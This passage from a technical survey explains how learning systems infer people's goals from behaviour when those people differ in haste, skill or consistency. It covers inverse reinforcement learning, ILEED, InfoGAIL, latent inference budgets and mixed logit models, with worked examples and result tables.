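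The ambiguity also makes it hard for a system to recognise manipulation. If an advertisement gets someone to buy a product, it may have made them want the product, or it may have interfered with their judgement without changing what they want. Both explanations predict the purchase, but a system that uses the first will count the advertisement as a success.

### Supplying the missing judgement

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Behaviour alone isn't enough to infer a goal, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small set of them into the learner.

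Some of these assumptions are easy to state, such as that people rarely want to spill things. A learner that assumes this can reject the explanation that someone carries cups carefully because they want to spill them but are bad at it. Other assumptions are harder to state. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a person who drinks coffee every morning, but perhaps only because they can't wake up without it. A helpful system might conclude that they would prefer to drink less. But it might also conclude that everyone who avoids heroin is making a mistake, since people who try it then behave as if they want it. Most of us accept only the conclusion about coffee, and a record of behaviour isn't enough to justify treating the two cases differently.

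Neither the hurried cup carrier nor the unhurried one wants anything strange, so the learner needs a more precise assumption to tell them apart. It would have to assume a number, such as beta = 1 for everyone or a normal penalty of 1 for each second. People don't usually know such numbers even for themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements also vary with culture, citing a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

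The way a person reaches a decision can reveal a goal that the decision alone does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who seems very confident. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win money, and call because she has calculated that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

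This requires knowing what the parts of the program mean, which is much harder to establish for the parts of a human brain. In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's cards. That is good evidence if we assume she isn't trying to lose in some roundabout way, which is again a normative assumption.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

A more general assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out a person who consistently pursues the opposite of their goal. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could start from this assumption and work out a person's biases from data.

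Simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Each move had a chance of taking them sideways instead of in the direction they chose. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of a bad move. Each of the six types also had a version with random noise added, making twelve in all. The learner had to assume that a person plans in the same way in every grid.

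The learner's planner was a neural network designed to imitate the step-by-step calculation of a good plan. Shah and colleagues first trained it on simulated people who planned perfectly. They then showed it 8,000 policies from one type of person and adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit those policies. They calculated that a robot planning perfectly with the inferred rewards would collect, on average, 86.4% of the maximum true reward.

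Without the initial training on perfect planners, the robot collected only 2.6%, but this version was better at predicting what people would do. It correctly predicted 72.4% of perfect planners' actions in new grids with the same rewards but moved walls, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training. It also predicted better for all five kinds of biased people without noise. The network had found a planner and a set of rewards that together predicted actions well, but the rewards were useless without that planner. This is the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and the better predictions did not reveal it.

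A learner that assumes people are too close to perfectly rational will favour the explanation in which a person never makes mistakes and wanted every spill. Assuming near-rationality also can't help the learner distinguish between two people who are equally rational. For example, the hurried and unhurried cup carriers both follow the Boltzmann model and usually choose what is best for them at the time.

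### Tasks with a known goal

A learner can also study how a person behaves when their goal is known, and use that to interpret their behaviour when it isn't. In the cup example, suppose the person plays a game in which the penalty for a spill is exactly 200, and the learner recovers 200 for beta times L and 2 for beta times h, so it can calculate that beta = 1 and h = 2. If it later watches the person at home and recovers 50 and 2 for the same two products, it will infer that the penalty for a spill at home is 50.

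This works only if the person's traits are the same at home. If the person is unhurried there and chooses more steadily, with h = 1 and beta = 2, the true penalty at home is 25. The learner can't detect the change because beta times h is still 2.

Shah and colleagues tried this approach with 7,000 policies for which the learner knew the rewards and 1,000 for which it had to infer them. The table shows what percentage of the maximum reward the robot collected. It includes results for learners that assumed from the start that people plan perfectly or follow the Boltzmann model. All four versions used the same kind of neural network.

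| Simulated person | Assumes perfect planning | Assumes Boltzmann | Starts near rational, then adjusts | Learns from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 86.7 | 82.1 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 79.2 |
| Underconfident, with noise | 86.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
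| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 98.5 |

Learning from known rewards has the best average, mainly because it did so well with noisy people who give in to temptation. The overconfident and underconfident people are more relevant to carefulness. Overconfident people take short routes past penalties because they underestimate the chance of slipping, while underconfident people go a long way round. For both groups, learning from known rewards never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions, though a designer wouldn't know in advance which assumption was better.

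The neural network was a large source of error. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an almost exact calculation of the best plan, the robot collected 98.1% of the maximum reward for perfect planners, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. This calculation also scored 97.5% for overconfident people and 98.9% for underconfident ones, even though it did not account for their bias. It failed badly when there was noise, scoring 8.7% for noisy overconfident people.

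These scores probably understate the harm from misjudging carefulness. Shah and colleagues suspect that the robot often did well because it only had to find the square with the best reward and stay there. It could do that without knowing the size of the penalties, which a learner most needs to get right when people differ in carefulness.

### Learning the reward without a planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also use tasks with known rewards in *Supervised Reward Inference*, but without a planner. One neural network summarises recordings of a person's behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in a given situation. They train both networks on many tasks until the predictions match the known rewards.

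With unlimited training data, the predicted reward provably approaches the average of the rewards the person might have had, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. A robot that plans with this average does as well on average as is possible given what the behaviour reveals. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network is flexible enough, that training finds its best settings, and that the people the system later observes come from the same distribution as those in the training data.

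The experiments used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 situations labelled with their reward. In one test, the recordings showed the arm gesturing towards where an object should go without ever picking it up. The score, averaged over time, was 1 when the object was at the goal and 0 when it was as far away as at the start. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for robots trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the recordings scored zero or less.

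In another test, the recordings showed the arm circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. Because the goal was always opposite the circled point, the learner could work out where it was. On a task where the arm had to reach the goal, the robot scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 with true rewards. When the data was cut to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each, the score fell to 0.50. On the harder task of moving an object to the goal, the same cut lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02.

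Schwarzer and colleagues also repeated Shah and colleagues' grid experiment, with 5,000 tasks for training and 2,000 to check the training. Their method came close to the maximum score for all twelve types of people, and always did at least as well as learning a planner from known rewards. The poor scores in the 2019 experiment were therefore partly due to the method, and a learner with enough labelled examples can correct for biases that nobody has described to it.

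All the demonstrators were computer programs, though, and each experiment used the same kind of behaviour in training and testing. The method also can't separate people whose behaviour is identical. Suppose half the people in the training data are like the hurried cup carrier, with a spill penalty of 200, and half are like the unhurried one, with a penalty of 100. For anyone who behaves like them, the system will predict a penalty of 150. In a workplace where nine out of ten such people are in a hurry, the correct average is 190, but the system will still predict 150, and no one could detect the error from recordings made there.

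Tasks with known rewards that resemble ordinary life may also be hard to find. A researcher can pay people for carrying cups without spilling, but those people may be more careful with their own carpet than with the researcher's. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

### Several people and several environments

The remaining proposal is to observe the same goal under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when this is enough, assuming the learner already knows the planner. Their demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model from the previous section. The learner knows the weight of the bonus for random choices (λ), the discount factor and the probability of each outcome.

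Even then, a single policy leaves a lot open. Choose any number v(s) for each state s, and the following reward function will produce exactly the observed policy π:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and v(s) is the total value, including the bonus, that the person expects from state s onwards. Their behaviour doesn't reveal v(s). Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n unknowns.

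If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action depends only on how often the person takes it. This resembles the explanation that whatever the person does is right. Cao and colleagues remark that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make a similar assumption by treating the demonstrator as someone who doesn't look ahead.

A second policy for the same reward function can determine the rewards if it comes from a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. In the lid example from the previous section, the choices of someone with a discount factor of 0.9 show only that a + 0.9b = 1, where a is the reward for stopping and b the reward for arriving with the lid. Someone with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.95 finds the lid better by 1.5, so a + 0.95b = 1.5. The two equations together give the true values, b = 10 and a = −8 (our illustration).

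According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner can't identify the reward from a pair of environments if potential shaping (moving reward between time steps) in the first can make the same change to the reward as a possibly different shaping in the second. Two rooms that differ only in wall colour would not be enough, since every action has the same consequences in both.

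Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Suppose the learner believes the two people's discount factors are 0.9 and 0.91, but the second is really 0.92. The second person then finds the lid better by 1.2, and the learner infers b = 20 and a = −17. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be very sensitive to small errors, and this sensitivity is likely when the two conditions are nearly alike.

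One person's behaviour as a deadline approaches can sometimes vary enough to identify their reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that these changes in behaviour can identify the function up to a constant if it stays the same over time and the learner already knows the reward at the end. The person must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and their actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths. But the proof doesn't cover someone who becomes more hurried near the deadline, because their reward function changes as each second matters more to them.

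The results for two people also require them to share a reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same assumption, as do some algorithms that estimate people's traits. If one person minds spills more than the other, the learner will attribute the difference in their behaviour to their circumstances. The learner has even less information if it can't tell which choices came from the same person.

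None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the learner knows λ, which plays the same role as 1/beta. If λ is unknown, doubling λ and every v(s) doubles the rewards but leaves the policy unchanged in every environment. Reversing their signs reverses the sign of every reward and also leaves the policy unchanged. The reversed values describe a person who pursues the opposite of their goal. Data from more environments can't rule out such a person, so the learner has to assume that λ is positive.

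## Estimating each person's trait together with the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a learner has to assume something about how people plan to estimate a person's traits and goal together. Some researchers list the biases a person might have. Others compare many people who share a goal, or train a neural network to find the differences between them. Each assumption works for only some kinds of carelessness.

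### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, described a family of possible people and used Bayesian inference to choose among them. Each possible person has a reward for each of several restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a noise parameter equivalent to beta, and a strength of hyperbolic discounting, k. They value a reward that is d steps away at

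$$\frac{\text{reward}}{1 + k\,d}$$

With k = 1 per day, such a person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but on day 30 takes the 100 dollars rather than wait one more day for the 110.

The person's plans also depend on how they expect to choose later. A naive person assumes that they will weigh the options later as they do now, so in the model they predict their future choices using delays measured from today. A sophisticated person knows that they will be tempted, and resets the delay to zero when predicting each future choice.

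Suppose someone wants to eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest path goes past a donut store. In our illustration, a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, while the café is worth 2 on arrival and 10 one step later, so the café is better overall, by 12 to 4. With k = 1 and the café three steps past the donut store, a person ten steps before the store gives the café a discounted value of 0.81 and the donut 0.41, and so sets off for the café. At the store's door, the café's value is 2.5 and the donut's is 7, so a naive person goes in, whereas a sophisticated person foresees giving in and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

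The learner observes one or more of these walks. For each point on a grid of rewards, beliefs, k, noise and planning types (including no discounting), it multiplies the probability of the observed steps by a uniform prior, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives a joint distribution, showing which values are likely together. For example, if someone heads for the café and ends up with a donut, either their choices are very noisy or they are naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the donut, because they set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donut.

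In one case, the learner sees three walks by the same person, two ending at a donut store and one at the café. A learner whose model omits discounting would infer that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the café visit followed the long route that a sophisticated person would take to avoid temptation. This result depends partly on the prior, since the probability rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

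Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, of whom 54% thought the person preferred the café. This is weak support for the model, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points (our calculation) and the result is therefore compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations for a single walk, which the researchers sorted into four main kinds. The three most likely kinds for each walk were the same for the model and the participants, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. This suggests that the model's interpretations of behaviour roughly match people's. But people can also be wrong about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

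The method can infer only the biases that its designers included. Hurry is easy to add, but each added quantity multiplies the number of combinations to evaluate. Five quantities with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, and a sixth raises the total to a million.

### Many people with one goal

If many people pursue the same goal, a learner can use their agreements and disagreements to estimate how skilled each person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called ILEED. Its input is a set of recorded actions, each labelled with the person who took it but not with that person's skill. It assumes that person i acts like an expert with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random:

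$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Here π* is the expert's policy and |A| is the number of available actions. The skill level ρ can vary with the situation, because someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. A neural network describes each situation by the skills it requires, and each person has a score for each skill. Training adjusts the network, the scores and the expert's policy together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. ILEED outputs a policy and everyone's skill levels. It doesn't infer a reward function, so a robot that uses it can only imitate the expert.

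The same behavior can fit more than one combination of skill and expert policy. If someone takes the detour 70% of the time, they may be an expert in a task where experts do that, or they may have ρ = 0.4 in a task where experts always take it (our illustration). Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the expert's policy if it already knows which skills each situation requires and those requirements overlap enough. Wrongly attributing behavior to low skill in one situation then makes the learner's predictions worse in others. In practice, the learner has to estimate the required skills too.

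In a simulated task with obstacles, ILEED scored 0.91 when only one of ten demonstrators was competent, compared with 0.18 for plain imitation, which treats everyone as equally skilled. When all ten followed a trained policy 99% of the time, ILEED still scored higher, 0.94 to 0.63. Much of ILEED's advantage in this task therefore doesn't come from distinguishing skilled demonstrators from unskilled ones.

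The results from real people raise the same doubt. Six people of three skill levels operated a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of these operators, robots trained with ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best competing imitation method. With only the two least skilled operators, the rates were 46.7% and 39.3%. With all six, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. If the gain came from giving skilled people more weight, it should have been largest when the group was most mixed.

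The estimated skill levels contain some information. When Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating, ILEED ranked the groups correctly from their endgame moves alone, although its estimates only ranged from 0.921 to 0.933. ILEED can also combine people's strengths. With three simulated demonstrators, each an expert at one task and almost random at two others, the learned policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. This was the only experiment in which letting skill vary with the situation helped.

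*REALM* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuning language models, and argues that knowing who wrote each label is enough to estimate expertise without quality ratings. The estimate depends on mistakes being random guesses, but a hurried person takes the short route every time. If nine hurried people always take the short route and one careful person always takes the detour, ILEED will fit the data best by rating the nine as experts and the careful person as someone who picks at random.

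### When everyone errs in the same direction

The method of Beliaev and Pedarsani, which the first section introduced, is a successor to ILEED that infers a reward function and allows for one-sided errors. In its simplest form, the shared reward is a weighted sum of features f, such as the number of spills and the seconds taken, with weights θ. Person i, whose bias is ε, acts on

$$r_i = (\theta + \varepsilon_i)^{\top} f$$

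with their own beta. For each person, the algorithm computes the gap $g_i$ between the average features in their recordings and those that the current model predicts. It then makes three updates, each scaled by a small step size:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \sum_i \beta_i\, g_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \leftarrow \varepsilon_i + \beta_i\, g_i, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + (\theta+\varepsilon_i)^{\top} g_i$$

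If someone spills more often than the model predicts, the updates lower that person's perceived penalty for spills, and slightly lower the shared penalty too. Beta rises when the person scores higher on their own perceived reward than the model predicts, and falls when they score lower.

These updates don't determine θ. If we add any amount to θ and subtract it from everyone's ε, the predictions stay the same, because they depend only on the product of beta and (θ + ε) for each person. Every value of θ, including zero, can therefore fit the data equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani recognise this problem, and when they use neural networks for the rewards, they penalise the squared size of the personal errors to keep each person's reward close to the shared one.

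This penalty pulls θ towards the average of what people appear to want. Suppose three colleagues in a busy café act as if each second costs 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, although it would cost 1 if nobody were rushing them (our illustration, with each beta known). A shared cost of 2 requires personal errors of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, with squares summing to 0.08. The correct shared cost of 1 requires errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with squares summing to 3.08. The learner therefore picks 2, and the hurry becomes part of the estimated goal. Data from more colleagues in the same café wouldn't help. The learner would need data from someone known to be unhurried, or some other evidence about the cost of a second.

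The experiments didn't test this case. In simulated grids, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each person's errors from a distribution centred on zero, so the errors tended to cancel. The new method's policies earned on average 30.3% more reward than those of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, over 121 combinations of noise and distortion with five simulated people each. In one grid, the simulated people went to one corner too often. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning overvalued that corner, and the new method largely corrected the error.

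The method also did well in Lunar Lander with three noisy, biased demonstrators and no further access to the game during training. Its policy scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.84 for ILEED and 0.81 for a method that treats all the recordings as one person's. When the demonstrators were neither noisy nor biased, all three methods scored about the same as the best demonstrator.

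A source of data can look unreliable for reasons unrelated to skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program playing the Atari game Qbert with recordings of human players. The humans played better, averaging 17,340 points against the program's 14,760. But their recordings came from web browsers, with different colours and a different frame rate, and every method did badly when it learned from them alone. With both sources, the new method scored 9,336, compared with 8,049 from the program's recordings alone. The human data therefore helped, but a low beta for the human players would have reflected how their games were recorded rather than how well they played.

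Outside the grids, Beliaev and Pedarsani didn't check whether the inferred rewards were correct, and they give no guarantee that their method infers better rewards than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does.

### Sorting people into types

A learner with little data about each person can assume there are only a few types of people. The standard way to fit such a model is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each person's type and re-estimating how each type behaves. Beliaev and colleagues trace this approach to Dawid and Skene, who used it in 1979 to estimate the error rates of individual observers.

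In our illustration, four people each cross the room with a cup ten times, and the learner assumes that each person is one of two types, A or B. It starts by guessing that the types are equally common, that A takes the detour 60% of the time, and that B takes it 40% of the time.

In the expectation step, the learner computes the probability that each person is type A. The first person took nine detours and one short route. This is (0.6/0.4)⁹ × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 25.6 times as likely for A as for B, so the probability of type A is 25.6/26.6, or 0.96. The learner then credits A with 96% of that person's detours:

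| Person | Detours in ten crossings | Probability of type A | Detours credited to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.96 | 8.66 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.92 | 7.35 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Total | 23 | 2.27 | 17.4 |

In the maximisation step, the learner uses these credits to re-estimate the types. Type A has 17.4 detours in 22.7 crossings, a rate of 77%. Type B has the remaining 5.6 detours in 17.3 crossings, a rate of 32%. The learner now estimates that 57% of people are type A. It then repeats both steps with the new values. No round can make the data less probable, and after a few rounds the rates settle at about 85% and 30%.

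As with individual people, these rates don't show whether the types differ in haste or in their goals. With a 6-second detour and beta = 1, the rates fit two types who both assign a penalty of 200 to a spill, where the first type assigns a penalty of 1.04 to each second and the second type assigns 1.47. They fit equally well if both types assign a penalty of 1 to each second, and the first assigns a penalty of 193 to a spill and the second assigns 129. Expectation-maximisation finds the groups, but the designer has to decide which quantities may differ between them.

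The labels are also arbitrary. If the learner starts with A at 40% and B at 60%, it finds the same two groups with the names swapped, and the data are as probable as before. A program that always treats "type A" as the careful type will copy the wrong people about half the time if it starts from random guesses. Averaging the two runs is no better, because it gives both types the same rate, 57.5%. If A and B start with identical rates and shares, the learner can't separate them.

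A designer can prevent swaps by requiring type A to take more detours than type B, or by asking a person which type is which. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which learns from demonstrators of unknown skill, takes the second approach. It describes its classification method as effectively clustering the unlabelled data, and then uses a small number of human queries to label the clusters correctly. This fixes the swap, but a person who labels the detour-takers "careful" may still be wrong about why they take detours.

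### Limits on thinking time

A hurried person may take the short route because they never considered the detour. The Boltzmann model can't represent this, because the probability of an action depends on how good the action is and not on how hard it was to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, make thinking time the hidden trait. They assume that person i runs a known planning procedure and stops after b steps. The learner averages over the possible values of b:

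$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\; P(a \mid s, R, b)$$

The input is a set of recorded choices, grouped by person or by kind of person. Training adjusts the reward function R and each group's distribution $p_i$ to make the choices as probable as possible. To limit the computation, Jacob and colleagues use planning procedures that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time. Running such a procedure once to the largest b also gives the answers for every smaller b.

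In the cup example, suppose someone has beta = 1 and a spill penalty of 200, but considers a 6-second detour on only half of their crossings (our illustration). They take the detour 44% of the time, so a Boltzmann learner that also assumes beta = 1 infers a penalty of 144. A 1-second detour would reveal the mistake. The learner expects this person to take it 99% of the time, but they take it only 50% of the time because they still overlook it on half of their crossings.

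Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in mazes with five exits, who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of their moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted beta. It recovered the five depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model showed no significant difference between the people. This was an easy test, because the learner was given the exact planning procedure that had generated the data. Jacob and colleagues attribute the method's many wrong predictions to errors in the inferred rewards, so estimating the trait accurately was not enough to get the goal right.

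They then used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. Thinking further here means anticipating how the listener will interpret a word. For example, a speaker may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple. The method inferred that the least successful pairs of players used words literally, and that better pairs sometimes thought a step further. But grouping players by skill barely improved the predictions. The method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a fitted beta. When it grouped rounds by difficulty instead, it scored 82.7%, below the 83.3% of a model in which everyone is literal.

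The chess results are the most relevant to haste, because the rules of each game limit how long the players can think. Encouragingly, the thinking time inferred from moves alone rose from the fastest games to the slowest. It also rose with the ratings of the player and the opponent. When the method grouped games by time limit, it predicted 44.15% of moves correctly, again only a small gain over the 43.61% for an earlier method that fits how far players rely on their first impressions. The players' goal was known in advance to be winning, and Jacob and colleagues learned the value of positions from a separate set of about 6 million moves and then kept it fixed. The experiment therefore tested how well the method estimates a trait, but not whether it can separate the trait from an unknown goal.

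### Codes that a neural network finds

All these methods require someone to say in advance what kind of trait to look for. Neural networks can instead look for any differences between recordings. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, train a policy that receives a code as an extra input, such as a choice between 0 and 1. At the start of each simulated drive, the computer picks a code at random and keeps it until the drive ends. Three networks then train together:

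- The policy network drives the car, given the road and the code.
- The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's driving from the human recordings, and the policy learns to fool it.
- The third network guesses the code from what the car is doing, and the policy earns a bonus when the guess is easy.

The bonus means the policy has to drive differently under different codes while still looking human, because otherwise it could ignore the code and drive in one average style. Training produces a policy whose driving style can be changed by changing the code, and a network that can assign a code to each human recording. Like ILEED, InfoGAIL doesn't infer a reward function.

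Li and colleagues tested the method on 80 recordings of people overtaking in a racing simulator. One code came to represent passing on the left and the other passing on the right. The third network correctly classified 81.9% of the moments in these recordings, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for a network trained with the correct labels. In another set of recordings, the codes separated turns in the inside lane from those in the outside lane.

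The side on which someone overtakes has little to do with how careful they are. The bonus rewards any difference that is easy to recognise, so once a network has learned one, the bonus gives it no further push to learn carefulness. Carefulness may also be harder to find because Li and colleagues simplified the third network to guess from one moment at a time. That can be enough to tell which side a car is on, but not whether a driver is consistent, which takes many moments to show.

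The assumed frequency of each code can also cause one code to mix different traits. These experiments assumed that both codes were equally common. If only 10% of the human drives are reckless, such codes can't correspond to careful and reckless drivers. At best, one code would produce only careful driving, and the other would produce a mixture with 20% reckless drives (our illustration). As with expectation-maximisation, the numbering is arbitrary, so someone has to inspect the driving to find out what each code means.

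*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar code to infer goals. The method trains on unlabelled recordings of related tasks, such as walking in different directions. One network infers a code from a recording, and another computes the reward from the situation, the action and the code. Training includes a bonus, like InfoGAIL's, to make the reward depend on the code. After training, the method can infer a code from a single recording of a new task. That code determines a reward function, which a robot can use to learn the task.

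This worked even when the robot couldn't succeed by copying the recording. In one test, Yu and colleagues recorded a route around a barrier to a new target, then moved the barrier to the other side. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the −5.4 of an expert trained on the true reward, while the robots that imitated the recording scored about −29. In another test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. It scored 153 with the inferred reward, compared with 331 for the expert, and the competing methods all scored below zero.

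All the demonstrators were programs that pursued their goals equally well, so the code only had to represent the goal. The model likewise assumes that people can differ in what they want but not in how they plan, so a hurried person's code would represent the hurry as part of their goal.

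## Averaging over an unknown trait

A learner can estimate how careful or hurried each person is from hundreds of recordings of them. With only two or three recordings per person, these estimates are mostly noise, which can distort the inferred goal. The learner can instead marginalise, averaging over how careful or hurried each person might be.

### One average for each person

If person i makes the choices $c_{i1}, c_{i2}, \dots$, the likelihood of a reward function r is

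$$p(\text{data} \mid r) = \prod_i \int \Big[\prod_t p(c_{it} \mid r, z)\Big]\, p(z)\, dz$$

Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood. The learner averages over types once for each person's whole record, then multiplies these averages across people. The product over choices is inside the integral because a person keeps the same traits throughout their record.

Estimating a trait separately for each person can bias the estimate of an effect they all share, even when the learner observes unlimited people. Suppose everyone crosses the room twice, once with a half-full cup and once with a full one. A person's caution adds the same amount to the log-odds of the detour both times, and the amount is negative for someone in a hurry. A full cup adds another 2 for everyone, and this is the effect the learner has to estimate. If it also fits a caution value for each person, its estimate of the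 effect approaches 4 instead of 2 as the number of people grows.

The error comes from having only two crossings per person. Infinite caution or infinite haste best fits someone who makes the same choice both times, so their choices provide no information about the cup's effect. Among people who take the detour once, 88% take it with the full cup, which corresponds to log-odds of 2. But the best-fitting caution for each of these people is minus half the cup's effect. This cancels half the effect, so the learner has to estimate it as 4 to reproduce the 88%. If the learner instead averages over the correct distribution of caution, its estimate approaches 2. With a hundred crossings per person, the two methods would nearly agree.

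### Two answers from the same person

The distribution of traits matters even for a single comparison. Suppose output x is better than output y by 1, and half of the annotators are consistent (beta = 3) while half are hurried (beta = 0.5). Consistent annotators choose x with probability sigmoid(3) = 0.95 and hurried ones with probability sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62, where the sigmoid function converts log-odds to a probability. Overall, annotators choose x 79% of the time. Fitting a model with one type of annotator to this rate gives log-odds of 1.31, although the average of 3 and 0.5 is 1.75. The fitted value is lower because probabilities level off near 1, so the consistent annotators' high beta adds relatively little to the overall rate.

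The single-type model also misestimates the relative sizes of differences. If x is better than a third output by 2, annotators choose x 86% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.85. The model therefore estimates that this difference is 1.4 times as large as the first, when it is twice as large.

Averaging avoids this error only if the learner has the right prior over traits. Suppose the learner's only data is one answer per person, and 79% of people chose x. Three different assumptions about traits fit this data perfectly but lead to different estimates. If the learner assumes the correct mixture of types, it infers that x is better by 1. If it assumes that everyone has beta = 1, it infers 1.31. If it assumes that a fifth of people answer at random and the rest have beta = 1, it infers 1.81.

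A second answer from each person helps. The chance that the same person picks x twice is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9526^2 + 0.6225^2) = 0.647$$

If the learner treats the two answers as independent, it calculates 0.7875² = 0.620 instead. The difference of 0.027 is the variance between people in the probability of choosing x, so people differ in some lasting way. The effect grows with the length of the record. A person picks x ten times in a row 31% of the time, but a model that assumes independence predicts 9%.

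Averaging separately for each answer discards this information, because it treats every answer as coming from a newly drawn annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, average this way within each comparison. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that this loses "persistent annotator identity". Averaging per answer is the same as averaging per person only when each person answers once.

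Averaging per person lets the learner infer how often each type of person chooses x. If it knows that there are two equally common types, the square root of 0.027, about 0.165, is each type's distance from the overall rate of 0.7875. The types must therefore choose x with probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.62. To estimate how common each type is as well, the learner needs at least three answers per person. Even then, it has to assume that people make a fresh choice each time, because someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it produces a similar pattern.

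### The same model in economics

Economists have averaged over people's differences since 1980, when two groups used the method to study demand for cars. They call the method mixed logit; "logit" is their name for the Boltzmann model. McFadden and Train (2000) prove in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can match as closely as one likes the choice probabilities of any model in which people choose the option with the highest utility. Utility in that model may depend on things the researcher can't see.

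The theorem doesn't determine which distribution of traits to use, and McFadden and Train acknowledge that the data may not identify the distribution a researcher chooses. This flexibility also means that a good fit is weak evidence about why people differ.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show how much the assumed distribution can matter. They used a Danish survey in which 2,197 people chose between two routes that differed in travel time and cost, up to eight times each. Dividing a person's sensitivity to time by their sensitivity to cost gives the value they place on an hour, which is the price on time from the cup example, measured in money. The table shows four of their models. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the answers, so values closer to zero mean a better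 fit.

| How travellers may differ | Log-likelihood | Value of an hour, in kroner |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −11,379 | 38 |
| In consistency only | −10,257 | 9 |
| In sensitivity to time and to cost, independently | −9,463 | Median 21, mean 170 |
| In sensitivity to time and to cost, with correlation | −9,327 | Median 26, mean 87 |

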